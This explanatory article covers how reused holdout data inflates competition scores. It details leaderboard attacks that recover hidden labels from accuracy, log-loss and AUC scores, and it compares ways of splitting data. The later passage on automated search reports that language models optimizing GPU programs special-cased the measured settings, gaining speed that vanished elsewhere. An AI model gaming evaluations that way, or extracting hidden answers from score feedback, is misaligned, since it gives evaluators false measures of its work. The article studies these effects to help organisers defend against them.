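# Submission limits, intermediate leaderboards and holdout sets in machine-learning competitions

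## Why a score on reused holdout data can mislead

In a machine-learning competition, teams write programs that predict something, and an organiser ranks the teams by how well their programs predict answers hidden from the teams. Companies and universities run these competitions on all kinds of prediction problems. Netflix organised a famous one, and Kaggle, the most widely used platform, listed 1,461 active and finished competitions in 2019.

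### How a competition works

The organiser starts with examples whose answers it already has, such as photographs labelled with the animal each one shows. It gives entrants some of these with their answers, as training data from which their programs learn. The rest are the holdout data. Entrants usually receive these photographs too, but not the answers. A submission (or entry) is a list of predicted answers, one for every holdout example. The organiser compares the list with the true answers and returns a score, in the simplest case accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. A leaderboard ranks the teams by their best score so far. As *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) points out, the organiser never sees the program itself, so it cannot retrain the program on other data to check a suspicious score.

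Entrants can look at a score, change their program and submit again, so many organisers split the holdout data into two sets. Entrants see their scores on the public set during the competition, while their scores on the private set stay hidden until the end and decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kaggle does this. The platform shuffles the two sets together, and entrants predict answers for every example without knowing which set it belongs to. The server scores each submission on both sets but shows only the public score.

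Throughout, n is the number of hidden examples used to compute a score, and k is the number of submissions scored on them. A public set of 4,000 examples is a realistic size for a worked calculation, since Kaggle's Dogs vs. Cats competition had 3,750 examples in the public set, 8,751 in the private set and 1,225 submissions.

### How far to trust the score of an entry fixed in advance

The organiser wants to know an entry's true performance, which is its accuracy over the whole source the examples came from. The score estimates this from n examples.

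Take an entry whose makers have never seen a score on the holdout data. Each hidden example then works like one toss of a biased coin, which comes up "right" with a probability equal to the entry's true accuracy, and the score is the average of n independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits how often the average can stray:

P(|score − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n)

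Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence, ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n). For n = 4,000 this is about 2.1 percentage points. This margin applies regardless of how the program works or how complicated it is. It is also conservative. For an entry with a true accuracy of 80%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.2 points.

For k entries, all fixed before anyone sees a score, the organiser wants every score to be close to the truth at once. The chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so it is at most 2k exp(−2ε²n), the form that Blum and Hardt give. With n = 4,000, the margin for 1,000 entries is about 3.6 points, which is 1.5 points more than for a single entry. A million entries would raise it only to 4.7 points, because k enters the formula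 for the margin only through its logarithm. If entrants did fix everything in advance, an organiser would have little reason to limit submissions.

### Picking the best of many

A leaderboard draws attention to the highest score, and the highest score is too high on average even when each separate score is unbiased.

Suppose 100 entries all have a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and their errors are independent. On a holdout set of 4,000 examples, each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 4,000), or about 0.63 points. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The leader should therefore score about 81.6%, which is 1.6 points above its true accuracy, by chance alone.

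| Entries fixed in advance (n = 4,000) | 95% margin covering all of them | Expected excess of the best score, if all are truly 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 0 |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates the same effect with a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. A single entrant has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right, but among 1,000 independent entrants the chance that at least one does is 18%. The paper also calculates that if 100 entries each have a true accuracy of 90%, their expected best score on 3,000 test examples is 91.35%. With 1,000 entries, it is 91.73%. This excess can hide real progress. A new entry whose true accuracy is about one point higher than that of the 1,000 has only a 10% chance of matching or beating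 their expected best score.

Real entries tend to get the same examples wrong, because teams train on the same data and often start from the same published models. Their scores therefore tend to be too high or too low together, which shrinks the effect. Real entries also differ in quality, and the weak ones have little chance of reaching the top by luck. When Møllersen and Holsbø include both features in the simulation, the excess for 1,000 entries drops from 1.7 points to about 1.0. The 1.6 points in the worked example are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction for a real competition.

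In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained models with 30 randomly drawn configurations of hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a developer chooses before training. They then compared choosing among the 30 by accuracy on a separate validation set with choosing by accuracy on the same test set used for the reported result. Across 40 combinations of model and benchmark, choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 points on average. The configurations were all drawn without looking at any score, so the experiment measures only the effect of selecting among them.

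The ranking hardly changed when every model had this advantage, and the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. When only one model at a time had it, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one other model. The second case roughly resembles a team with thirty submissions competing against teams with one each, which suggests that unequal numbers of submissions can distort a ranking more than a large total number does.

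### Adapting to the scores

So far the entries have been fixed, and only the choice among them has depended on the scores. In a competition, entrants also use earlier scores to build new entries. Blum and Hardt model each new entry as a function of all earlier entries and their scores. Those scores were computed from the hidden answers, so the new entry depends on them too. Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly, because the coin-toss picture behind it requires an entry that is independent of the sample.

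A competitor can raise her score on reused holdout data without seeing the hidden answers or improving her program. Suppose the task has two possible answers, and on 400 of the 4,000 public examples her program does no better than a coin toss. She divides these 400 cases into 40 groups of ten. For each group in turn, she reverses all the answers and submits, keeping the change if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls. The better version of each group has on average 6.2 correct answers, compared with 5 expected by chance. After 41 submissions she has gained about 49 correct answers, or 1.2 points, but her program is exactly as good on fresh examples as before. If she had instead fixed 41 sets of random answers for the same 400 cases beforehand and taken the best, she would have gained only about 0.5 points. Smaller groups produce a larger false gain. With one example per group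 and 401 submissions, she would have all 400 cases right, a gain of 5 points.

When entries depend on earlier scores, the union bound has to cover every entry that could have arisen from some sequence of scores. An accuracy score on 4,000 examples can take 4,001 values, so the second entry could be any of 4,001, the third any of 4,001², and so on. For ten submissions, the guaranteed margin grows from 2.7 points to about 10. For a thousand, it exceeds 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

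This rough count somewhat overstates a real problem. When k entries are fixed in advance, the worst error on a holdout set of n examples grows in proportion to √(log k / n). Once entrants adapt to earlier scores, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n) on any problem with two possible answers. The boosting attack, which builds a high score from random guesses, reaches that rate. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) starts from this known result for two-answer problems.

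A score on reused holdout data can mislead even when the test set is hidden and no test example has entered the training data, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. The problem also occurs outside competitions. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an analyst who uses the data to select promising variables and then runs a textbook significance test on them. The test's stated error rate does not account for the selection.

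This inflation is called adaptive overfitting: a score is too high because earlier scores on the same holdout data influenced the entry. The adaptivity gap measures it as the entry's score on the reused holdout data minus its performance on fresh data from the same source. For an entry fixed in advance, the gap is only sampling error and averages zero, while in the example of the 40 groups it averages 1.2 points.

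Opinion has changed on how large the gap gets when ordinary entrants try to build good programs. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting, but Roelofs and colleagues later examined 120 of them and found little overfitting.

### Other reasons for a fall in scores

A drop from the public score to a later one does not prove adaptive overfitting, because several other causes produce similar drops. Limiting submissions would not address any of those causes.

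Overfitting to the training data happens before anyone submits the program. The program fits the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on all others, which normally shows in its first public score. On a simplified digit-recognition task, the small networks of Fregonara and colleagues scored 100% on their training examples and between 54% and 65% on new ones.

When many scores are close, noise alone can cause a large shake-up, which is the change in rank between the public and private leaderboards. Roelofs and colleagues therefore warn against reading a large shake-up as a sign of overfitting, as competitors often do. If 100 equally good teams compete and none of them adapts to the public scores, the public leader would on average finish around fiftieth on the private leaderboard.

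In a shift between data sets, the later examples come from a different source or are harder. In a 2014 Kaggle competition on decoding brain activity, the hidden data came from seven people, and the organisers divided it between the public and private sets by person instead of at random. A random split prevents this shift because both sets follow the same distribution.

Without a random split, the causes are hard to separate. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for ImageNet, a much-used image-recognition benchmark, and saw accuracy fall by 11 to 14 points. They divide such a drop into three parts:

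old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The distribution gap is the difference in true accuracy between the old source of images and the new one. Sampling error on 10,000 new images is at most about one percentage point, so the drop in accuracy must come mainly from the distribution gap or from adaptation to the old images. Later models, which developers had tuned after years of results on the old images, lost the least accuracy, whereas adaptation should have made them lose the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that most of the drop occurred because the new images were slightly harder.

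Leaked answers are a separate problem from holdout reuse, because an entrant who has them doesn't need to learn anything from scores. During Kaggle's Personalized Medicine competition, a team found the first-stage test data, including the labels, on a public website. The competition then moved to a second test set.

### The organiser's dilemma

The cleanest protection against adaptive overfitting would be to score every submission on new hidden data. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) presents this as the ideal but notes that splitting one data set into a separate piece for each analysis requires far more data points than analyses. If the public examples in Dogs vs. Cats had been split among its 1,225 submissions, each submission would have been scored on three examples, far too few to tell a good entry from a bad one.

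An organiser could also return no scores until the end, which statistical doctrine tends to favour. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes, however, that practitioners reused their test sets freely and that the field advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards. In the ImageNet replication, each point of accuracy that separated two models on the heavily reused images corresponded to about 1.1 points on new images, so years of feedback had helped developers find models that really were better.

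Organisers therefore have good reason to give feedback, since entrants can use a score to learn whether an idea worked. But the score also contains information about the hidden answers, and an entrant cannot avoid receiving it. The more her later entries reflect that information, the less reliably the organiser can use the same examples to judge how good those entries are.

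## How returned scores reveal the hidden answers

A full-disclosure leaderboard returns the score of every submission, either exact or rounded. Kaggle's leaderboard worked this way in 2015, rounding scores to five decimal places. To measure how much such a leaderboard leaks, Blum and Hardt designed the boosting attack, in which a competitor climbs the public ranking by submitting random answers, with no need for a program or for looking at the examples. The attack is named after boosting, a machine-learning technique that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

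### The boosting attack step by step

On a task with yes/no answers, the attacker does the following:

1. She makes up k submissions by tossing a coin for every answer.
2. She submits them and notes the scores.
3. She keeps the submissions that score 50% or more.
4. On each example she takes a majority vote among the kept submissions, and she submits the result.

Here is a case with five public examples and six random submissions.

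| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Right | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | yes | no | yes | yes | no | | |
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 | yes |
| B | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes |
| C | no | yes | no | yes | no | 2 | no |
| D | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 3 | yes |
| E | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 1 | no |
| F | yes | no | no | no | yes | 2 | no |
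| Vote of A, B and D | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 | |

Submissions A, B and D each get two examples wrong, but mostly different ones, so their majority vote is right on four of the five examples. With so few submissions, the vote can also be less accurate than the individual submissions. It improves accuracy reliably only when many more are combined.

The vote does no better than chance on examples outside the public set, because those examples had no influence on which submissions the attacker kept. She doesn't need to know which examples are public.

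### How much the attack gains

The accuracy of a random submission on n examples averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The kept submissions, which score above 50%, exceed it by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, or 0.4/√n. For n = 4,000, the standard deviation is 0.79 percentage points, so a kept submission is right on about 50.6% of the public examples on average.

About k/2 submissions survive the selection. On any one public example, the number of correct votes exceeds half of the votes cast by (k/2) × 0.4/√n on average, and it varies with a standard deviation of about ½√(k/2). Dividing the first quantity by the second shows how many standard deviations the correct answer is ahead, and the normal distribution function Φ turns this lead into a probability:

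expected public accuracy ≈ Φ(0.8 √(k/2n))

For k = 400, the result is 57% when n = 4,000 and 52% when n = 40,000, while true accuracy stays at 50%. As long as k is small compared with n, the gain is close to 0.23 √(k/n), so doubling it takes four times as many submissions.

She can do better by also using the low scores. If she reverses all the answers in a submission that scores 49%, it scores 51%. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated this variant on 1,000 labels, and the public score climbed from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. With all k submissions in the vote, the formula becomes Φ(0.8 √(k/n)), which predicts 79%. Feldman and colleagues also give more weight to submissions whose scores are further from chance. They prove that this weighting is the best possible for an attacker who submits random answers and decides on each example separately.

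| What the attacker does with 400 random submissions | Expected public accuracy, n = 4,000 | Expected public accuracy, n = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best one | 52.3% | 50.7% |
| Takes a vote among those at 50% or more | 57.1% | 52.3% |
| Reverses the others and takes a vote among all 400 | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| Takes a vote among all 400, weighted by score | 62.4% | 54.0% |

Blum and Hardt state the general result as a theorem. If every returned score is within 1/√n of the exact one, then with probability 2/3 the vote has a public accuracy of at least 1/2 + c√(k/n), for some positive constant c. They also express the result as leaderboard error, the largest difference, at any time in the competition, between the best score shown and the true performance of the best entry so far. On a full-disclosure leaderboard, the attack pushes this error to at least the order of √(k/n).

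Only the last submission depends on any score, so the attacker can prepare all the others in advance and send them in together. One round of feedback is then enough. Returning the same scores more slowly would delay the attack without weakening it.

Blum and Hardt tested the attack in a simulated competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them public, and averaged the results over five runs. The leaderboard greatly overstated the accuracy of the final vote, which stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels. For 1,000 submissions on a public set of this size, the formula gives a public accuracy of 61%. They also tested their alternative leaderboard, the Ladder, which shows a new score only for a clear improvement. Under a version of the attack adapted to it, the Ladder showed no more inflation than chance would produce among k random entries.

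### Why rounding to five decimals does not help

An accuracy score on 4,000 examples moves in steps of 1/4,000, or 0.00025, so a score reported to five decimals reveals the exact number of correct answers. A much less precise score would also work, because the attacker only has to know whether a submission scored above or below 50%, and a typical submission differs from 50% by between half and one percentage point.

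If the organiser rounds scores to two decimals, almost half of the random submissions show 0.50, and the attacker can't tell whether those are above or below chance. If she ignores them and takes a vote among those showing 0.51 or more, about a quarter of the total, she still reaches 58% with 400 submissions. That is slightly more than the simple attack achieves with exact scores, because the submissions she ignored carried the least information.

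The theorem's guarantee holds for any rounding error up to 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,000 examples and 0.005 for 40,000. Rounding to five decimals would exceed this limit only with more than ten billion public examples. Rounding coarse enough to exceed it would also hide the differences that competitors care about. At the KDD Cup 2015, a data-mining contest, the first two entries were only 0.0003 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015).

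Very coarse rounding stops the simple attack of submitting random answers. With scores rounded to one decimal, practically every random submission on 4,000 examples shows 0.5. But a competitor with a reasonably accurate program can get around this. She changes some of its answers to lower its score until the displayed value is about to drop from 0.7 to 0.6. Small random changes can then move the displayed score between the two values, so she can again learn from each submission whether a change helped.

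Gallego (2026) proves in *Gaming Without an Attacker* that a search can inflate its score in proportion to √(k/n) even if each submission returns only one bit, whether the new candidate beats the old one, provided its candidates can treat individual test cases differently. Publishing exact ranks without scores can also reveal the answers. Zheng describes an attacker who submits the same random answers from two accounts, except for one answer that she reverses in one of them. Whichever account ranks higher has that answer right. She then copies the better list to the lower-ranked account, reverses the next answer there, and repeats the process until she has every public answer. This takes roughly one submission per example and requires a leaderboard that separates entries differing by a single answer.

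### Scores that leak more than accuracy

An accuracy score shows how many answers are right but not which ones. Many competitions instead ask for probabilities and score them by log-loss. For each example, the log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the entrant gave to the correct answer, and the score is the average over all examples. The entrant can choose the probabilities so that each example's correct answer has an identifiable effect on the score.

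An attacker could submit probabilities of "yes" of 73.1%, 88.1% and 98.2% for three yes/no examples. These are chosen so that a true "yes" lowers the total log-loss by 1 on the first example, by 2 on the second and by 4 on the third, compared with a true "no". If all three answers are "no", the total is 7.46. If the returned average is 0.819, the total is 2.46, which is 5 lower. Only 1 + 4 gives 5, so the answers are yes, no, yes. This log-loss has eight possible values, one for each possible set of answers, whereas an accuracy score on three examples has four.

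*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with unlimited precision, a single log-loss score can reveal every label in a data set of any size. The paper also gives attacks that work with limited precision and with noise added to the scores. In practice, the number of digits and platforms' limits on extreme probabilities restrict how many labels an attacker can read at once.

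Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used such an attack in a real competition on cervical cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images in three categories, and Kaggle returned the log-loss on all of them up to five times a day. In most rounds, Whitehill probed six images with specially chosen probabilities. He gave each image not yet probed a probability of one third per category, which adds a known amount to the loss. A computer then searched the 729 possible labelings of the six images for the one that matched the score. After 98 rounds he had all 512 labels and a perfect score, and ranked fourth of 848, without training a classifier. By comparison, a boosting attack with 98 accuracy scores on 512 yes/no labels would reach about 60% accuracy. The final ranking used a larger test set, on which he fell to 225th.

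Rounding the scores makes this kind of attack less accurate. Whitehill simulated an attack on 2,048 examples in three categories, without knowing which 512 of them the leaderboard scored, and tried to infer four labels from each submission. With scores shown to five decimals, he inferred 93.6% of the scored labels correctly, compared with 59.4% at three decimals and 38.8% at one, where guessing would be expected to get 33.3%. Showing fewer digits therefore gives an organiser who scores by log-loss some protection, though these figures apply to one particular attack.

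AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is another common score for yes/no tasks. It is the share of pairs, each with one "yes" and one "no" example, in which the program gives the "yes" example the higher value. In the 2015 paper, Whitehill gives a case in which a contestant assigns four examples the values 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and receives an AUC of 0.75. This score is possible only if there are four pairs, so two answers are "yes" and two are "no", and exactly one pair is in the wrong order. That pair must be the examples given 0.5 and 0.6, so the answers, in the order listed, are yes, no, yes, no.

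AUC usually leaks much less on larger sets. A contestant who knows that a set has 45 "no" and 55 "yes" examples, and who scores 0.985, can be certain of the labels of her 7 lowest-ranked and 17 highest-ranked examples, but she had probably got those right already. Whitehill also proves that the number of labelings compatible with a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the set, so checking them all is feasible only for very small sets. However, *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* (2017) found that in some cases adding examples at first reduced the number of compatible labelings.

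### Why more possible answers make the attack harder

Knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes/no task, but rules out only one option when there are ten. With ten options, random submissions are also right only a tenth of the time, their scores vary less than on a yes/no task, and the wrong votes on each example are spread over nine answers.

For m possible answers and an attacker with no prior knowledge of the labels, Feldman and colleagues prove that the false gain is at most on the order of √(k/(mn)), apart from a logarithmic factor, as long as k is below about n/m. Their practical attack reached only √(k/(m²n)), but *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) gives an efficient attack that reaches √(k/(mn)). The number of submissions needed for a given false gain therefore grows in proportion to the number of possible answers,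 so an attacker needs about 500 times as many submissions with 1,000 possible answers as with two.

A real competitor knows something about the labels, which removes much of the protection. Feldman and colleagues attacked ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and 50,000 test images in the version they used, starting from a standard model with 75.1% accuracy. When they used the model's probabilities only as a starting point, 5,200 submissions added 0.42 points. Attacking only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points. When they also restricted the choice on each image to the two categories the model rated most likely, making the task binary, the gain was 3.0 points. For an organiser, then, the relevant m is the number of answers that remain plausible given a good model's predictions, and the relevant n is the number of examples on which that model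 has low confidence.

Random submissions reveal almost nothing when a task has very many possible answers. In the ARC Prize, a competition on abstract puzzles, each answer is a whole grid of coloured cells, and a random grid will almost never be correct. Entrants can still learn from scores which of their serious attempts worked. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks and acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

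### From a deliberate attack to ordinary practice

The boosting attack shows how far a determined competitor can inflate a public score. It doesn't predict what happens in a typical competition, because honest entrants do not submit noise. Blum and Hardt also looked at a Kaggle competition on photo quality, in which 200 teams made about 1,800 submissions against 3,600 public examples. With that many accuracy scores on yes/no answers, one attacker could reach about 65% by starting from random guesses. In the real competition, the top 50 entries scored slightly worse on the public set than on the private one. The 120 competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined also suggest that large inflation is not typical.

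The attack can also start from real models' answers instead of random guesses. Allouah and Duchi used pairs of language models that tend to fail on different questions. For each submission, they picked one of the two models at random to answer each question. The final submission used, for each question, the model picked most often in the submissions that had set a new record. The attacker could make between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, depending on the benchmark, and saw only a single overall score each time it reached a new record. Across four benchmarks, the final submission came first on the reused questions in 0.8% to 76% of trials, but never on the questions the researchers had held back.

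A well-meaning competitor can follow much the same procedure without noticing. Suppose she has 400 candidate features, such as the weekday on which a customer signed up, and wants to know which help predict who will cancel a subscription. She adds each one to her program in turn, submits, and keeps it if the public score rises. Even if none of the features is related to cancelling, about half will raise the score because they happen to agree with slightly more than half of the hidden public answers. Her final program combines the features she kept, so their chance agreements add up as they do in the majority vote. If each feature counted as one equal vote, the program would score 57% on a public set of 4,000 customers and 50% on new customers.

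The false gain is smaller in a program that also has useful features, because the worthless ones can change a prediction only where the useful ones leave it uncertain. The competitor can also screen out most worthless features by testing each one on training examples she has set aside. The risk is greatest when she has little training data and relies on the leaderboard instead.

Automated search makes this kind of selection routine. Gallego had three language models improve programs for graphics processors on 22 tasks, keeping each new version only if it scored better than the last. Nobody told the models to game the score, yet 16 of the 53 programs that became clearly faster in the measured settings showed no such improvement in a setting the search had never measured. Nine of these 16 had special treatment for the measured settings. One program ran eight times as fast as the original in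 those settings and 10% slower in the new one. Measuring the adaptivity gap requires fresh data from the same source, so the 16 failures don't measure it, because the new settings differed in kind from the measured ones, for example in problem size. Two of the failures occurred because the hardware was already at its limit in the new setting.

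## Dividing the hidden data and scoring the final set once

Separate public and private sets let an organiser give feedback and still get a trustworthy final ranking. How well this works depends on the sizes of the two sets and how the organiser assigns examples to them. It also depends on nobody using private scores to choose an entry.

### The Netflix Prize

A well-known early example is the Netflix Prize, which began in October 2006. Netflix offered a million dollars for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Entrants trained their programs on more than 100 million ratings of one to five stars. The rules required each submission to predict another 2.8 million (Netflix, 2006). Netflix had divided these at random into a quiz set of 1,408,342 ratings and a test set of 1,408,789, and did not tell entrants which ratings were in which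 set. It published the quiz scores and used the test scores to award the prize.

Netflix at first made each team wait a week between submissions but soon shortened this to a day, the limit given in Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. Some teams apparently still tried to exploit the feedback by generating hundreds of slightly different predictions to fit the quiz set better. In *How to Design a Contest*, Trick recounts a discussion of this on the competition's forum. He considered the tactic self-defeating, because a team that overfits the quiz set will probably do badly on the second set.

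The score was the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. When the competition closed in 2009, a team called The Ensemble led BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos on the quiz set, 0.8553 to 0.8554. On the test set both scored 0.8567, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

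Both teams did 0.0013 or 0.0014 worse on the test set than on the quiz set, mostly because the test ratings were evidently a little harder to predict. Cinematch, which Netflix had trained on the training data alone, also did 0.0011 worse on the test set (0.9525 against 0.9514). Overfitting to the quiz set therefore accounts for at most about 0.0003 of the teams' difference, after 44,014 submissions from all teams. Any organiser can make the same check by scoring a fixed baseline program on both sets.

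### How many examples to hide

Few organisers have millions of hidden examples. For an entry with true accuracy p, the standard error of its score on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. The table assumes an accuracy of 80%.

| Hidden examples (n) | Standard error of one score | 95% margin | Lead needed to separate two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
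| 100 | 4.0 points | 7.8 points | 6.2 points |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |
| 4,000 | 0.63 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 40,000 | 0.20 points | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

The last column concerns two entries that are both right or both wrong on 90% of the examples. Those examples cancel out, and only the other 10% add noise, so the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1/n). The column shows 1.96 times this. Entries that are both right or both wrong on more of the examples need a smaller lead.

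In *How to Judge a Competition*, Pavao repeats a rule of thumb that Isabelle Guyon and others proposed in 1998, which is to hide 100/p examples, where p is now the error rate of the best program. That means 500 examples for an error rate of 20% and 10,000 for 1%. The best program then makes about 100 errors, give or take about ten by chance, so the organiser learns its error rate to within roughly a tenth of its value. This is precise enough to describe one program but often not to rank several. With 500 examples, the lead in the last column of the table would have to be 2.8 points.

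Pavao also measured how rankings depend on test-set size, using results from AutoDL, a challenge in automated machine learning. For each data set he drew random samples of the test examples, ranked the programs on each sample and checked how closely the rankings agreed. With fewer than 1,000 examples the rankings were unstable. On most data sets they hardly changed once the samples reached about 10,000, though he notes that ranking more programs, or more closely matched ones, may take more examples.

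A competition can also have too little data to produce a useful ranking. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes a competition on predicting a genetic feature of brain tumours from scans, with only about 310 samples. The scores were almost indistinguishable from those of random submissions, and the gap between public and private scores was unusually large.

When the number of hidden examples is fixed, a larger public set means a smaller private set. A larger public set gives entrants less noisy feedback and is harder to overfit, while a larger private set separates the finalists better. Dogs vs. Cats had 12,501 hidden examples, about 30% of them public. The next table compares that split with two alternatives, again assuming an accuracy of 80%. The third column shows the false gain from a boosting attack with 400 random submissions, in which the attacker reverses the low-scoring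 ones.

| Public / private examples | Standard error of a public score | Attacker's false gain on the public set | Lead needed on the private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 / 11,251 | 1.13 points | 17 points | 0.58 points |
| 3,750 / 8,751 | 0.65 points | 10 points | 0.66 points |
| 6,250 / 6,251 | 0.51 points | 8 points | 0.78 points |

Shrinking the public set from 30% to 10% of the hidden data makes the feedback much noisier and improves the final comparison only slightly. A very small public set therefore makes sense only if hidden examples are so scarce that the private set needs nearly all of them.

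### Random, grouped and time-based splits

The organiser first divides the data into training and holdout sets, then divides the holdout set into public and private sets. The two divisions can follow different principles. Netflix hid some of its customers' most recent ratings, so entrants had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, but it split the hidden ratings at random between the quiz and test sets. The first division determines what kind of new data a winning program can handle, and the second determines whether the public score is a fair guide to the private one.

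A random split suits both purposes when the examples are unrelated to each other, but it fails when they come in clusters. *How to Judge a Competition* gives the example of microscope images of cells from a limited number of patients. If images from the same patient are in both the training data and the holdout data, a program can do well by learning what that patient's cells look like. Its score will then overestimate how well it does on new patients. This error has nothing to do with repeated submissions, and the private set doesn't reveal it because the same patients are there too.

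The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all examples from one person, household or site in the same set. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams predicted outcomes such as a child's school grades and whether the household would face eviction. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues released the outcomes for half of the families as training data and divided the rest between a leaderboard set and a final holdout set (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020).

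Grouping reduces the amount of independent evidence. If each group has g examples, and ρ is the correlation between a program's successes on two examples from the same group, then n examples give about as much evidence as n/(1 + (g − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 4,000 images, 100 from each of 40 patients, give about as much evidence as 370 independent images if the correlation is a modest 0.1. The standard error at 80% accuracy is then 2.1 percentage points instead of 0.63.

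Groups also complicate the division between public and private sets. If both sets contain the same patients, entrants can adapt to those patients through the public scores and keep some of the benefit on the private set. If each set has different patients and there are only a few, as with the seven people in Kaggle's brain-decoding competition, the public and private scores can diverge because people differ. Assigning whole groups at random solves both problems only when there are many groups.

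A split by time suits forecasting, because under a random split an entrant predicting a shop's sales for one day could look up the days before and after. But a trend in the public period may not continue. In Kaggle's M5 Forecasting competition, teams predicted 28 days of Walmart sales, first for a public period and then for a private one. According to Bönisch and Losaria, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05, because this improved the public score and sales had risen in June in earlier years. In June 2016, sales did not rise as expected. Some teams in the public top 100 fell sharply, and some that had not adjusted their forecasts rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

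The teams had adapted to the public score, but a bigger public set from the same period would not have helped them, because a single period gives only one observation of the overall trend, however many products it includes. An organiser could spread the public set over several periods, or split one later period at random into public and private sets, as Netflix did. The random split makes the public score a better guide to the private one, but it doesn't test whether the winning program will still work when conditions change.

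### Running entrants' code on the organiser's server

Entrants who receive the inputs of the holdout examples, such as photographs or customer records, can label them by hand or search online for their source. The organiser can prevent both by asking entrants to submit programs and running them on its own server.

*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 competition on rating the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, which divided its hidden data into two sets. Participants submitted their programs in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. They could test the submission procedure on 12 practice cases, and then received scores on 197 validation cases, which served as the public set. The final ranking used 814 other cases. The organisers matched the two sets for disease severity and for patients'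 age, sex, race and ethnicity, so that the validation score would fairly indicate the final one.

Scores leak information even when the inputs are hidden. The boosting attack still works, because an entrant can write a program that produces arbitrary answers depending on the details of each image. Entrants can also adapt to the public score in the ordinary way, so a separate private set is as necessary as before.

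An organiser who has an entrant's program can run it again on other data, including data that did not exist at the deadline. In a Kaggle competition for the trading firm Optiver, entrants submitted models that predicted the closing prices of hundreds of stocks. After submissions closed, the models made predictions on new market data, and only those results counted. Bönisch and Losaria report that public scores had come close to perfect while private scores improved very gradually. They treat the difference as a warning about overfitting to a fixed test set, though changes in the market between the two periods may also have contributed.

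Running submitted code uses the organiser's computing time, and a program may crash or run too slowly on data its makers have never seen. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), the plan for a contest on predicting how well neural networks generalise, the organisers first run each final program on the data from the feedback phase to check that it finishes in time. If it does, they run it without a time limit on a separate private data set.

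### A second test set at the end

An organiser who cannot run entrants' code can hold back the final inputs until the last few days. The 2018 Data Science Bowl, a Kaggle competition on outlining cell nuclei in microscope images, did this by running in two stages (Caicedo, Goodman and colleagues, 2019, *Nucleus segmentation across imaging experiments*). In the first stage, which lasted about two and a half months, teams could make up to five submissions a day and see their scores on a test set of 65 images. A team that used its full allowance would have received about 375 scores on those 65 images, which invites overfitting.

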